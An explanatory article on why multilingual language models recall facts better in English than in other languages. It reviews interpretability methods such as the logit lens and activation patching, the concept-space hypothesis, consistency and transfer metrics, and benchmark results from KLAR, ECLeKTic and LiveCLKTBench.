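# Why multilingual language models recall a fact in English and miss it in other languages

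## The gap, and how a transformer answers a factual question

A multilingual language model is trained on text in many languages and can take questions in any of them. Such models tend to answer factual questions more accurately in English than in other languages, even when the question is the same. This drop in accuracy is called the cross-lingual gap. Since the weights and the fact are the same in both cases, the cause must lie in how the network processes the different wording.

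In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked LLaMA2, Meta's open-weight model from 2023, a question in Chinese about the capital of Canada. It answered 多伦多 (Toronto), but when they decoded its internal state partway through the computation, they found "Ottawa", in English. On their full set of 2,619 facts, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 got 81.4% right in English and 53.9% in Chinese. The simplest explanation for a miss is that the fact isn't in the model. That is hard to defend for the Ottawa error, though one example is little evidence about the others.

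### From a question to the next word

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as ⟨Canada, capital, Ottawa⟩. The question gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. Wang and colleagues put all their questions in the form "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:", so that the model must produce the object next.

LLaMA2 cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000 entries shared by all languages. Some entries are used in several languages. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Llamas Work in English?* that "an" is common in English, French and German. But "flower" and the Chinese 花 are separate entries with no link between them in the vocabulary, so the model has to learn any connection during training.

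For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version, and then updates it in 32 layers. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the update at position $i$ in layer $j$ is

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + a_i^{(j)} + m_i^{(j)}$$

Here $a$ is the output of the layer's attention part, and $m$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network. Each layer takes the running vector at a position and adds to it, leaving its number of entries unchanged. This running vector is called the residual stream.

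Attention is the only part that carries information from one position to another, and it does so only forwards, so the colon at the end of the question can receive information from "Canada" but not the reverse. The MLP works on each position separately. Many researchers regard the MLPs as a kind of lookup memory, where a pattern in the incoming vector triggers the addition of stored content.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix $U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model got the Canada question wrong because, after layer 32, the vector at the final colon produced a higher score for the beginning of "多伦多" than for the beginning of "渥太华", the Chinese for Ottawa.

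### Reading a vector and changing it

How did Wang and colleagues find "Ottawa" in the middle? They used the logit lens, a technique that a blogger writing as nostalgebraist published in 2020. Since the vectors have the same shape in every layer, one can take the vector at the last position $n$ after some middle layer $j$ and put it through the output matrix early, as if the model had no further layers:

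$$P(t \mid h_n^{(j)}) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}, \qquad z = U h_n^{(j)}$$

This gives a probability for every token $t$ at every layer. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a print statement, which a programmer inserts to see a program's values at that point. For the Canada question, "Ottawa" appears in the middle layers and the Chinese word for Toronto appears at the end.

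The lens's printout can mislead because training fits the output matrix to the last layer's vectors, and earlier layers may use a different code. Lu and colleagues call the lens's reliability in early layers questionable, so a blank there is weak evidence that the vector holds nothing. A refinement called the tuned lens trains a correction for each layer so that its readout matches the final prediction. Wendler and colleagues decided against it because a correction trained to match the final Chinese word would erase any English in the layers before it. In the Canada example, it would shift the middle layers' readout towards Toronto and hide any different answer there.

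A more basic limit is that a word can be readable in a vector without affecting the output. "Ottawa" might appear in the middle layers as a by-product while the model produces the Chinese answer some other way. Testing this requires activation patching, which means changing the vector and observing what happens to the output. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-specialists, makes the same distinction between reading the internal state with the lens and intervening on it with patching.

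To apply a patch to the Canada question, we would run the model on the English version and save the vector at the last position after, say, layer 20. We would then run the model on the Chinese version, replace the last position's vector after layer 20 with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish. If the output changes from Toronto to "渥太华", the saved vector was enough to produce the right answer, and the late layers can put that answer into Chinese. If the output is "Ottawa" in Latin letters, the vector carried the output language as well as the answer. If the output is still Toronto, the problem lies in something the patch didn't change, such as the vectors at the other positions.

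*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists ways to misread such a result, several of which matter for work across languages. One is to overlook the direction of copying. Copying a vector from the run that works into the run that fails tests whether the vector is sufficient for the right answer, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. A vector can pass one test and fail the other. If the answer needs two components at once, restoring only one does not recover it, but damaging either one breaks it. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one recovers the answer and damaging only one has no effect.

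Depth also makes patching results harder to interpret. A vector from layer 20 already carries the effects of the 20 layers before it, so a successful patch there does not show that the fault is at layer 20. It could be anywhere earlier in the model.

Patching also reveals only the parts of the model that handle the difference between its two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in vectors from an Italian version of the sentence shows where the model stores the language of the prompt, but could miss the machinery for recalling the fact, since that may be the same in both runs. Patching in vectors from "The Louvre is in" shows which parts deal with the landmark. A study of the cross-lingual gap needs both kinds of contrast.

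*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that older studies often identified components common to several languages without a causal test.

### Recall in English

The standard account of how a model retrieves a fact comes from English prompts and from models that are now old. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, added random noise to the subject of a prompt, which ruined the answer, and then restored single internal states from the clean run to see which of them brought it back. The early states that mattered sat at the last token of the subject, where the MLPs of the early and middle layers were at work. (Heimersheim and Nanda now recommend a second real prompt in place of the noise, because the noise sometimes fails to corrupt anything.)

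A year later, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out a sequence of steps by which a model recalls a fact. They studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each, such as "Beats Music is owned by".

The model first adds attributes of the subject to the subject's vector. At the last token of "Iron Man", in a late layer of GPT-2, the logit lens gives Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. Geva and colleagues took the top 50 tokens at the subject's last position and measured what share of them occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rises through the layers to nearly half. Switching off a run of early MLPs cut it by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%, so most of the added attributes come from the MLPs.

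Meanwhile, information about the relation moves to the last position. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to chosen words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45%, while blocking the subject in later layers lowered it by up to 60%. The last position therefore picks up the relation before it picks up anything decisive about the subject.

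The next step is extraction, in which attention picks out the one attribute of the subject that fits the relation. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update to the last position had the eventual answer as its top token, though that answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector.

If the same happens with Canada, the vector at "Canada" would accumulate information about Ottawa, Toronto and much else, and the model would have to use "capital" to select the answer. This is conjecture for this question, but it would explain why the wrong answer is a large Canadian city rather than a random word.

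Geva and colleagues examined only prompts that the model answered correctly, so their results don't show how recall fails. The roles of MLPs and attention also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but finds that the associations are more concentrated in attention in Qwen-type models.

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, repeated the tests on three multilingual models, again with correct answers only. They found the early MLP site at the end of the subject in EuroLLM and mT5 but not in XGLM. The relation did not strictly arrive before the subject. In EuroLLM and XGLM, the MLPs did much of the extracting for most languages, though attention still dominated in English. The account therefore seems more reliable as a description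 of which steps occur than of which components perform them.

### A hypothesis in three stages

The leading proposal for the multilingual case adds a stage at either end. Early layers map the words of the query language (the language of the question) into a shared concept space, where the same content has a similar representation whatever its language. Middle layers process that content, which includes recalling facts, and late layers map the result into the language of the answer. Wendler and colleagues call these stages input space, concept space and output space. On this view, the model receives the Canada question in Chinese, maps it to a representation close to that of the English question, recalls Ottawa, and then has to express it as "渥太华".

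This three-phase account is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is mixed. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) ran LLaMA3-8B on a thousand questions in each of five languages and found that the languages occupied separate regions in the early layers, converged towards the middle and separated again at the end. However, Japanese and Korean never fully converged. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), which follows internal features instead of decoded words, reports the same three phases in Llama 3.2 1B.

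Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, studied the same small model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and averaged the token vectors in each sentence. If the middle layers were neutral between languages, a Portuguese sentence should be no closer to the Portuguese average than its Spanish translation is. But in layer 8 of 16, 98 to 99% of sentences were closest to the average of their own language.

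The conflict is smaller than it looks. A vector of 2,048 numbers can clearly encode a sentence's language as well as its content, and an average over every token will pick up much of the language signal. But recall depends mainly on the vectors at the subject and at the last position. The strict version of the hypothesis, in which the middle layers carry no information about language, does fail. The version worth testing is the weaker claim that content in the middle layers is similar enough across languages for the same mechanisms to process it.

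If that much is right, recall can fail at three stages. First, 加拿大 may not activate the same information as "Canada", which is a failure of entity alignment, the matching of names for one thing across languages. Second, the model may identify the country but not retrieve its capital. Third, it may retrieve Ottawa but not produce the city's Chinese name.

The logit lens cannot distinguish a loss on the way in from a loss in the middle, because in both cases no right answer appears in the middle layers. Both count as recall failures. A loss on the way out is a conversion failure, and judging by the lens, the Canada case is one. Wang and colleagues mainly blame conversion. Lu and colleagues, using the smaller and newer Llama-3.2-3B, find that most errors happen earlier.

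Shared middle layers don't show whether a fact is stored once or separately for each language. Only 0.13% of LLaMA2's training text was Chinese, but by Wendler and colleagues' count that is still 2.6 billion tokens, so the model could easily have seen the capital of Canada named in Chinese. A correct answer in Chinese could therefore draw on what the model learned from English text, or on a second copy that it learned from Chinese. The question is harder to settle because the early MLPs, which supply much of the subject's content in Geva and colleagues' account, lie close to the layers that the hypothesis assigns to individual languages. A gap in accuracy between languages doesn't prove that there are separate copies either, since, as Fierro and colleagues note, a model may simply be sensitive to how a question is phrased.

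Telling the two sources apart requires controlling what the model reads. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) further trains an English model on Persian text that never mentions the facts' subjects. Anything the model then recalls about those subjects in Persian must have come from English. Under the strictest conditions, there was very little sign of such transfer.

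## How large the gap is and how it is measured

LLaMA2's accuracy is 81.4% in English and 53.9% in Chinese, a gap of 27.5 points. The best recent models show gaps of 6 to 9 points, on much more obscure facts. But the difference between two accuracies can leave out a lot of information, and researchers also use several other scores, which don't always change in the same direction.

Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions in English and in Japanese. It gets 80 right in English, 50 right in Japanese and 45 right in both. The gap is 30 percentage points. We can't work out the number right in both from the two accuracies alone, because it could be anything from 30 to 50.

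### Scores for a pair of languages

The full count for the example is:

| | Right in Japanese | Wrong in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in English** | 45 | 35 |
| **Wrong in English** | 5 | 15 |

Three common scores put the 45 on top and differ in what they divide it by. Consistency divides by the facts that are right in at least one language, the transfer score by the facts that are right in the source language (the one in which researchers assume the model learned the fact), and overall success by all the facts. With English as the source language:

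$$\text{consistency} = \frac{45}{85} \approx 53\%, \qquad \text{transfer} = \frac{45}{80} \approx 56\%, \qquad \text{overall} = \frac{45}{100} = 45\%$$

Unlike consistency, the transfer score depends on which language is the source. If Japanese were the source language, the transfer score would be 45/50, or 90%. Overall success is the accuracy in the source language multiplied by the transfer score (0.80 × 0.5625 = 0.45), so a model can raise it just by knowing more facts in the source language.

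A consistency of 53% indicates less sharing between the languages than it may seem to. If success in Japanese had nothing to do with success in English, we would still expect 40 facts to be right in both, which gives a consistency of 40/90, or 44%. The highest consistency possible with these two accuracies is only 50/80, or 62.5%.

Consistency also ignores wrong answers. If a model makes the same mistake in English and Spanish, the two languages probably share something inside it, and the score misses this. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, proposed a score called RankC that counts such cases. Each of their questions comes with a list of about ten candidate answers. For Steve Jobs's employer, the list includes Apple, Nintendo and Google, but also Germany and Berlin. They rank the candidates by the probability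 that the model assigns to each, once per language, and compare the two rankings:

$$\text{RankC} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\;\sum_{j=1}^{N_q} w_j\,\frac{|T_j \cap T'_j|}{j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{N_q-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N_q} e^{N_q-k}}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $N_q$ is the number of candidates for question $q$, and $T_j$ and $T'_j$ are the top $j$ candidates in the two languages. The weights $w_j$ shrink quickly as $j$ increases, so agreement at the top of the list matters most.

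Their worked example has three candidates for the original language of *The Godfather*. The model ranks them Italian, English, Russian when prompted in English, and Italian, Russian, English when prompted in Spanish. The top choices match, the top two share one candidate out of two, and the top three contain the same candidates. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the result is 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × ½ + 0.09 × 1 = 0.88. The model is wrong both times, since the film is in English, but RankC is still high, as intended.

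With ten candidates, a model whose top choice is always the same in both languages has a RankC score of at least 63%, so Qi and colleagues treat pairs at around 63% or above as highly consistent. Two random orderings of ten candidates would average about 16%. BLOOM-3b, a multilingual model from 2022, averaged 25% across pairs of 17 languages, and two older models, XLM-RoBERTa-large and mT5-large, averaged 32%, which are both much closer to the random average than to 63%.

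RankC is independent of accuracy, as Qi and colleagues describe it, only in the sense that it counts wrong answers as well as right ones. A model that is always right in both languages has the same top choice every time, so accuracy does raise the score. Still, in their tests, English accuracy rose from 42% to 55% between the BLOOM models with 560 million and 3 billion parameters, while average RankC rose only from 23% to 25%.

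### Facts that the model may have read twice

As with the capital of Canada, all of these scores are confounded because the training data may have contained the fact in both languages. The model could have learned all 45 facts in the example separately in each language, with nothing learned in English helping in Japanese. Famous facts, which make up most of the older datasets, are the most likely to appear in the training data in many languages.

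*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) uses Wikipedia to test whether a model can recall in one language a fact it probably learned in another. It covers 12 languages and uses articles that existed in only one of the 12 Wikipedias in July 2023. For example, only the German Wikipedia had an article on Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German. A model that can name Brad Pitt's German voice when asked in Korean has probably drawn on German text.

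The dataset began with a sample of 100 such articles per language, excluding very short ones and those with fewer than 100 views that year. Google's Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Human annotators then removed questions about science or general knowledge and added context where a foreign reader would need it, such as specifying that a Hebrew question about "Survivor" referred to the Israeli version. After machine translation and another round of human checks, 384 questions remained, each in 12 languages. Models answer in free text, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is given the Wikipedia passage, marks the answers.

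The design assumes that models have seen each article's facts several times in the source language. If that is wrong for an article, the model will probably fail in every language, which lowers overall success but does not change the transfer score. The design also assumes that a topic without an article in a language hardly appears in that language anywhere on the web. This assumption is weaker, and where it is wrong, the transfer score is too high.

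It sometimes fails, as with one Hindi question about Pavagadh, where part of a goddess's body is said to have fallen. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that the name appears on the web in English and Korean as well as Hindi. Models answer the question correctly in almost every language, and they may well have learned the answer from English text.

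To check whether their results depended on the main set's obscure topics, Goldman and colleagues built a second set from heavily viewed articles that were missing from at least one Wikipedia. They tested the models only in languages whose Wikipedia lacked the article. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 67.8%, against 65.0% on the main set, so the results don't seem to depend on obscurity.

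### The ECLeKTic results of early 2025

Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success, answering 41.6% of the questions correctly in both the source and the query language (41.3% in the paper's text, 41.6% in its results table). Its transfer score was 65.0%, so it missed about a third of the facts it knew when asked in another language. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored slightly lower on overall success (38.8%) and slightly higher on transfer (67.0%).

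Small open models did far worse. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 2.8% overall and 23.5% on transfer. Dividing the first score by the second shows that it knew only about 12% of the facts in their source language, compared with 64% for Gemini 2.0 Pro. It did badly on this test mostly because it didn't know the facts even in that language.

Script made a large difference. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer was high among German, English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Indonesian, which all use the Latin alphabet. Indonesian did about as well as the other six even though it is unrelated to them. The highest rate was 100%, from German to Indonesian, and the lowest was 23.5%, from Portuguese to Japanese. But the rates for single pairs rest on very few questions. ECLeKTic has only 16 German and 28 Portuguese questions, and 23.5% equals 4 out of 17.

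Transfer also depended on direction. Facts from Hindi sources carried over to other languages 78.6% of the time on average, while facts from other languages carried over to Hindi queries 59.6% of the time. A single figure for how close two languages are inside the model could not capture this difference.

Goldman and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to over 70 billion parameters. Transfer improved quickly up to 14 billion parameters, then gained only about 7 points over a further fivefold increase in size. Overall success kept rising, mostly because the larger models knew more in the source language. These results cover only one model family, but Qi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in BLOOM, where accuracy grew with size but consistency barely did.

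The most informative part of the paper is an experiment with hints. Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help with the same questions:

| Help in the prompt | Overall success | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 62.3% |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% | 64.4% |
| Name of the source language | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| Title of the article, in the source language | 47.4% | 75.8% |
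| Article text, in the source language | 94.3% | 96.0% |

When the prompt included the text, the model had little difficulty reading it in one language and answering in another. Poor comprehension of the question or poor general command of the query language is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures. Goldman and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in retrieving the fact from the model's weights.

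I would put less weight on the 75.8% than on the 70.0%, because a title can supply the answer as well as help the model recall it. The article behind the Brad Pitt question is about Tobias Meister, so its title is the answer, and the model only has to copy it or spell it in another script. Titles also seem to have helped within the source language, where dividing overall success by transfer gives an accuracy of about 63%, up from 55% without help. The name of the source language reveals much less about the answer and still added nearly 8 points, so the model could evidently recall some of the missing facts when given a hint.

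### New facts, taught in one language

A stricter way to rule out the possibility that a model learned a fact separately in each language is to teach it a new one. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses invented facts introduced during training, partly because raw accuracy reflects both transfer between languages and general skill in the query language. *LiveCLKTBench* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) uses real events that happened after the model's training data ends.

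They collect films, music videos and sports matches dated at least six months after the model's cutoff. They ask the model for a short summary of each and drop any for which the summary contains correct information. They then train the model further on documents about the remaining items, all in one language, and test it with four-option questions in the other languages. One question, for example, is about the final score of a baseball game in August 2025.

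Guo and colleagues tested six open models of about 7 to 12 billion parameters in English, French, Spanish, Japanese and Mandarin. Transfer scores ranged from 56.7% for OLMo-2-7B to 74.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, and overall success ranged from 22.1% to 41.4%. Transfer was weaker for Japanese and Mandarin than among the three European languages. It was also often weaker from English to Japanese than from Japanese to English. Larger models did better, but the gains shrank as size increased.

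Four of these models also took the ECLeKTic test, with very different results:

| Model | Transfer, ECLeKTic | Transfer, LiveCLKTBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.3% | 73.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 38.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.5% | 74.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17.2% | 56.7% |

The cleaner test gives higher scores than ECLeKTic, although it should give lower ones if leakage inflates ECLeKTic's scores. The multiple-choice format probably explains much of this. With four options, a model that knows nothing in the query language still gets about 25% by guessing. A rough correction for guessing lowers OLMo's score from 56.7% to about 42% and Qwen's from 74.7% to about 66%. Some questions are also easy to guess from general knowledge, such as one about the recurring theme in a pop song's lyrics that offers "Love and longing" as an option. General knowledge is no help in guessing a baseball score,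 and sports had the lowest transfer scores for every model.

Multiple choice also shows the model the right answer in the query language, so the model only has to recognise it. This effect matters more for the causes of the gap, because a model that finds Ottawa internally but can't produce "渥太华" could still pick it from a list. LiveCLKTBench is therefore poor at detecting conversion failures, although it is good at excluding facts the model had already read. ECLeKTic's free-text answers expose both recall and conversion failures but can't distinguish between them.

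### Newer models

Piratla and colleagues ran ECLeKTic on models from 2025. They use "transfer score" for the share of questions right in both languages, which Goldman and colleagues call overall success. Their 50.9% for GPT-5 is therefore not comparable with the earlier 65.0% for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and comparing the two would make it seem that models had got worse. The table below uses the definitions given above, and its last column is the share right in both languages divided by the share right in the source language.

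| Model | Right in source language | Right in query language | Right in both | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.9% | 51.3% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 58.6% | 50.9% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9% | 49.0% | 40.2% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3% | 30.9% | 23.7% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 36.3% | 29.0% | 72% |

On these figures, the best transfer score rose from 67% to 79% within about a year. GPT-5 mini is not the best model, but it has the smallest gap in the table, 3.8 points, because its source-language score was lower to begin with. The standard deviation of the source-language scores is about 2.5 points, so this gap may be due to chance.

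GPT-5 answers about 14 in every 100 questions correctly only in the source language, and about 8 correctly only in the query language. Its accuracies show only the difference, a gap of 6 points. The 8 are unexpected because the test's facts are supposed to be available only in the source language. Some facts could have leaked into the query language, or the answers could vary by chance from one attempt to the next. Chance variation fits Piratla and colleagues' view that answers in other languages are mostly less certain.

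Another test used the English part of MultiLoKo, a benchmark of locally relevant questions, translated into other languages. GPT-5 answered 65.2% of the questions correctly in both English and the other language, and DeepSeek-R1 answered 29.8%. Scores vary widely between models on both tests.

More recent figures come from *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026), which gives ECLeKTic results for Google's smaller Flash models:

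| Model | Gap in points (95% interval) | Accuracy in query languages (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 13.3 (10.5–16.3) | 29.4% (26.5–32.5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.4 (4.3–8.5) | 44.5% (41.1–48.1) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 (5.6–10.4) | 60.5% (56.8–64.3) |

Gemini 3 Flash learned more facts than its predecessor and answers far more questions correctly, but its gap between languages is no smaller. The two models' intervals overlap, so the gap may not be larger either.

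Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash think, or write out intermediate text before answering, halved its gap. Some of the progress since early 2025 may therefore come from thinking and not from better sharing between languages inside the network. A model that thinks first can translate the question into English, recall the fact in English and translate the answer back, all in plain text. Its score is then weak evidence about what happens in a single pass through the layers, where the three-stage account places the problem.

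The two sets of results also differ for the same model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Piratla and colleagues report 49.0% in the query languages and a gap of 10.9 points, while *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* reports 44.5% and 6.4 points. Papers can differ in their prompts, marking and method of computing the gap, so a change of 4 or 5 points between papers shouldn't count as progress.

### What distorts the figures

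Many studies of model internals look only at the first token of the answer, because that is what the logit lens and a patch at the last position show most directly. This can cause scoring errors that depend on the language. Wang and colleagues asked BLOOM in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on, and it answered 南美洲 (South America) instead of 南极洲 (Antarctica). Both names begin with the token 南, so a first-token check would mark the answer correct. The same check would catch the error in English, where the two names begin differently. In this case, first-token scoring overstates the model's accuracy in Chinese and understates the gap between Chinese and English.

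Wang and colleagues built a dataset called KLAR partly for this reason, and they scored whole answers. KLAR contains the 2,619 facts used for the LLaMA2 figures, in 17 languages, and covers 20 relations such as capital, continent and religion. They took the facts from the collection that Qi and colleagues had used and reworded the questions to put the answer last. They also dropped relations with several right answers, because a question such as which country borders France can't be scored properly if the answer key lists only one country.

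They also rejected RankC, arguing that it depends on predicting the next token. That objection seems misplaced, since Qi and colleagues average the probability over all the tokens of a candidate answer or of the completed sentence. The better objection is that RankC, like multiple choice, does not require the model to produce the answer itself.

Translation errors also affect the measured gap, nearly always by lowering scores in languages other than the source. GPT-3.5 translated KLAR's question templates from English into the 16 other languages, and the translations were checked by hand or by translating them back. One clumsy template affects every fact with that relation. ECLeKTic translates each question from its source language into the others, so any harm from translation counts as part of the gap. The choice of facts can also bias the result. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their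 facts are probably more relevant to the Western world, which favours English.

Marking free-text answers also biases the measured gap. In manual checks, Piratla and colleagues found their marking model largely accurate in English and slightly less accurate in other languages. The extra errors widen the measured gap if they are mostly correct answers marked wrong, and narrow it if they are mostly wrong answers marked correct.

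Names that look alike in two languages have the opposite effect to bad translations. "Ottawa" is spelled the same in English, French and Spanish, so a model that always produced the English name would be right in all three and wrong in Chinese, Korean and Arabic. Wang and colleagues found the lowest consistency for languages with non-Latin scripts, possibly in part because the model has to convert the name in those languages. Low consistency for Korean therefore doesn't by itself mean that the fact is harder for the model to recall when asked in Korean.

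Shared spelling can help on the question side too. Across 53 languages, Qi and colleagues found that the number of word pieces two languages have in common correlated with RankC at about 0.7 for all three models. The correlation for how closely related the languages are was only 0.28 to 0.40. They suspect that facts spread between languages in a shallow way, through shared word pieces. In one of their examples, BLOOM-3b correctly placed David Cameron's work in London when asked in Russian, but in Moscow when asked in Ukrainian. The two questions had little vocabulary in common, although the languages share a great deal. The correlation can't confirm their explanation, because languages with common word pieces also tend to have a common script and similar names for things.

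When Piratla and colleagues put the source language's names into the translated ECLeKTic questions, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60 to 70% of the performance they had lost. So the same model will show a much smaller gap on a test with many names spelled identically across languages than on a test without them.

Questions whose answer is a year avoid several of these problems, because the model has no name to convert into another script and a simple program can mark the answer. About 18% of ECLeKTic's questions are of this kind, and Piratla and colleagues used them as a cleaner subset. Translation errors still affect this subset. For example, one question asks when the first Rock Basement festival took place, but the name was translated as "Rock Cellar" in the Chinese version. The model got the year wrong until the researchers restored the original name.

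## English words in the middle layers

Researchers decode a model's layers one at a time to find where inside the network an answer is lost, which accuracy scores can't show. Most of this work builds on an experiment by Wendler and colleagues. They wanted to know whether Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English, internally translates a non-English prompt into English, works on it in English and then translates the result back.

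The researchers ran all three sizes of the model, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively. Each prompt needed an obvious next token that belonged to a single language, so they searched the vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations and chose 139, including 花 ("flower"). They used the logit lens at the last position of the prompt to measure the probabilities of both words in each pair at every layer. For German, French and Russian, they translated the list and dropped any word that starts with the same token as its English counterpart, such as "photographier".

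A translation prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth, "fleur", for the model to translate. A repetition prompt has the same layout but with Chinese on both sides, so the model only has to copy. A cloze prompt gives two solved examples and then a sentence with a gap, such as a description of something that people give as a gift and find in gardens. Cloze prompts are the most like factual questions, because the answer doesn't appear in the prompt in any language.

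### "Flower" before 花

On the translation and cloze prompts, all three sizes behaved alike. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability. The lens's output there was close to noise, with an entropy of about 14 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about 16,000 of the 32,000 tokens. Around the middle, the entropy dropped and the English word's probability rose sharply. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's late and rose steeply over about the last five layers. The other languages followed the same pattern, as did Mistral-7B, which is not a Llama model.

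The exception was repetition in Chinese, where the probability of the Chinese word rose together with that of the English word or before it. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the model's vocabulary explains this. All their Chinese words are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words, and a model may rely less on English when a word has its own token. Their test on Estonian doesn't fit this explanation well. Only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers on the repetition prompts.

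### Why a concept space and not a translation

It is tempting to conclude that Llama-2 translates "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into 花. Wendler and colleagues decided against this reading after examining the vectors themselves. They measured how close a vector $h$ lies to the output matrix's rows $u_t$, one for each of the $v$ tokens, and called the result token energy:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_t \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

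The denominator is the same measure applied to the rows themselves, so the row for a typical word would score about 100%. When the 70-billion-parameter model translated into Chinese, the score stayed at around 20% up to layer 70, including layers 41 to 70, where English dominated the lens's output. It then rose to 30% as Chinese replaced English. So even where "flower" is clearly the lens's top word, most of the vector points in directions that have little to do with choosing the next word.

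Wendler and colleagues suggest that these directions carry context, the required output language and other content. This is the concept space of the three-stage account. In their view, English words show up because the vector for a concept lies closer to its English word than to its word in other languages, since so much of the training text is English. The model would then use English as a pivot for meaning without translating into English words.

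A slight lean is enough to fill the lens's output with English. Since the softmax is exponential, the ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\frac{P(\text{English word} \mid h)}{P(\text{Chinese word} \mid h)} = e^{\,h \cdot (u_{\text{en}} - u_{\text{zh}})}$$

In the largest model, the vectors have a length of about 90 and the rows a length of about 1.5, so the highest possible score for a word is around 137. If the English word scores 3 points higher than the Chinese one, it is 20 times as probable.

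One weakness of the energy argument is that even the last layers, whose only remaining task is to pick the next token, score no more than 30%, so 20% in the middle layers is not as low as it sounds. The measure also doesn't show what the other directions contain. The measurements are still evidence against the crudest version of the translation account, in which the network arrives at an English word and starts again from there. If that were the case, the vector should be about as close to the output words in layer 60 as in layer 80.

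### The same course with factual questions

Wang and colleagues applied the method to the KLAR questions, using LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M, which has 24 layers. At each layer, they recorded how highly the lens ranked the correct answer in the language of the question and in English. Both versions ranked low in the early layers and began to rise at about layer 12 in LLaMA2 and layer 15 in BLOOM. At layer 28 in LLaMA2 and layer 19 in BLOOM, the English answer began to fall while the answer in the language of the question kept rising.

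Another of their tests did without the output matrix. They took the vectors at the last position for questions in two different languages and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the same fact in two languages, the average peaked at around 0.8 in the middle layers of both models. But this could be high merely because both prompts are questions, or because both ask for a capital. For comparison, they therefore also paired questions that shared only the relation, and questions that shared neither relation nor answer:

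| Questions, each in a different language | Similarity drops in LLaMA2-7B | Similarity drops in BLOOM-560M |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Canada, official language of Spain | about layer 9 | about layer 9 |
| Capital of Canada, capital of Spain | from layer 12 | from layer 15 |
| Capital of Canada, capital of Canada | layer 28 | layer 19 |

Before layer 9, the vectors at the last position are about equally similar whether or not two questions have anything in common, so they hold hardly any information about what the question asks. Then pairs of questions about different relations become less similar, which means that the vector now carries the relation. Once the vectors for the capital of Canada and the capital of Spain separate, they also hold information specific to the fact. Vectors for questions about the same fact stay similar across languages until the late layers, where those for different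 languages move apart.

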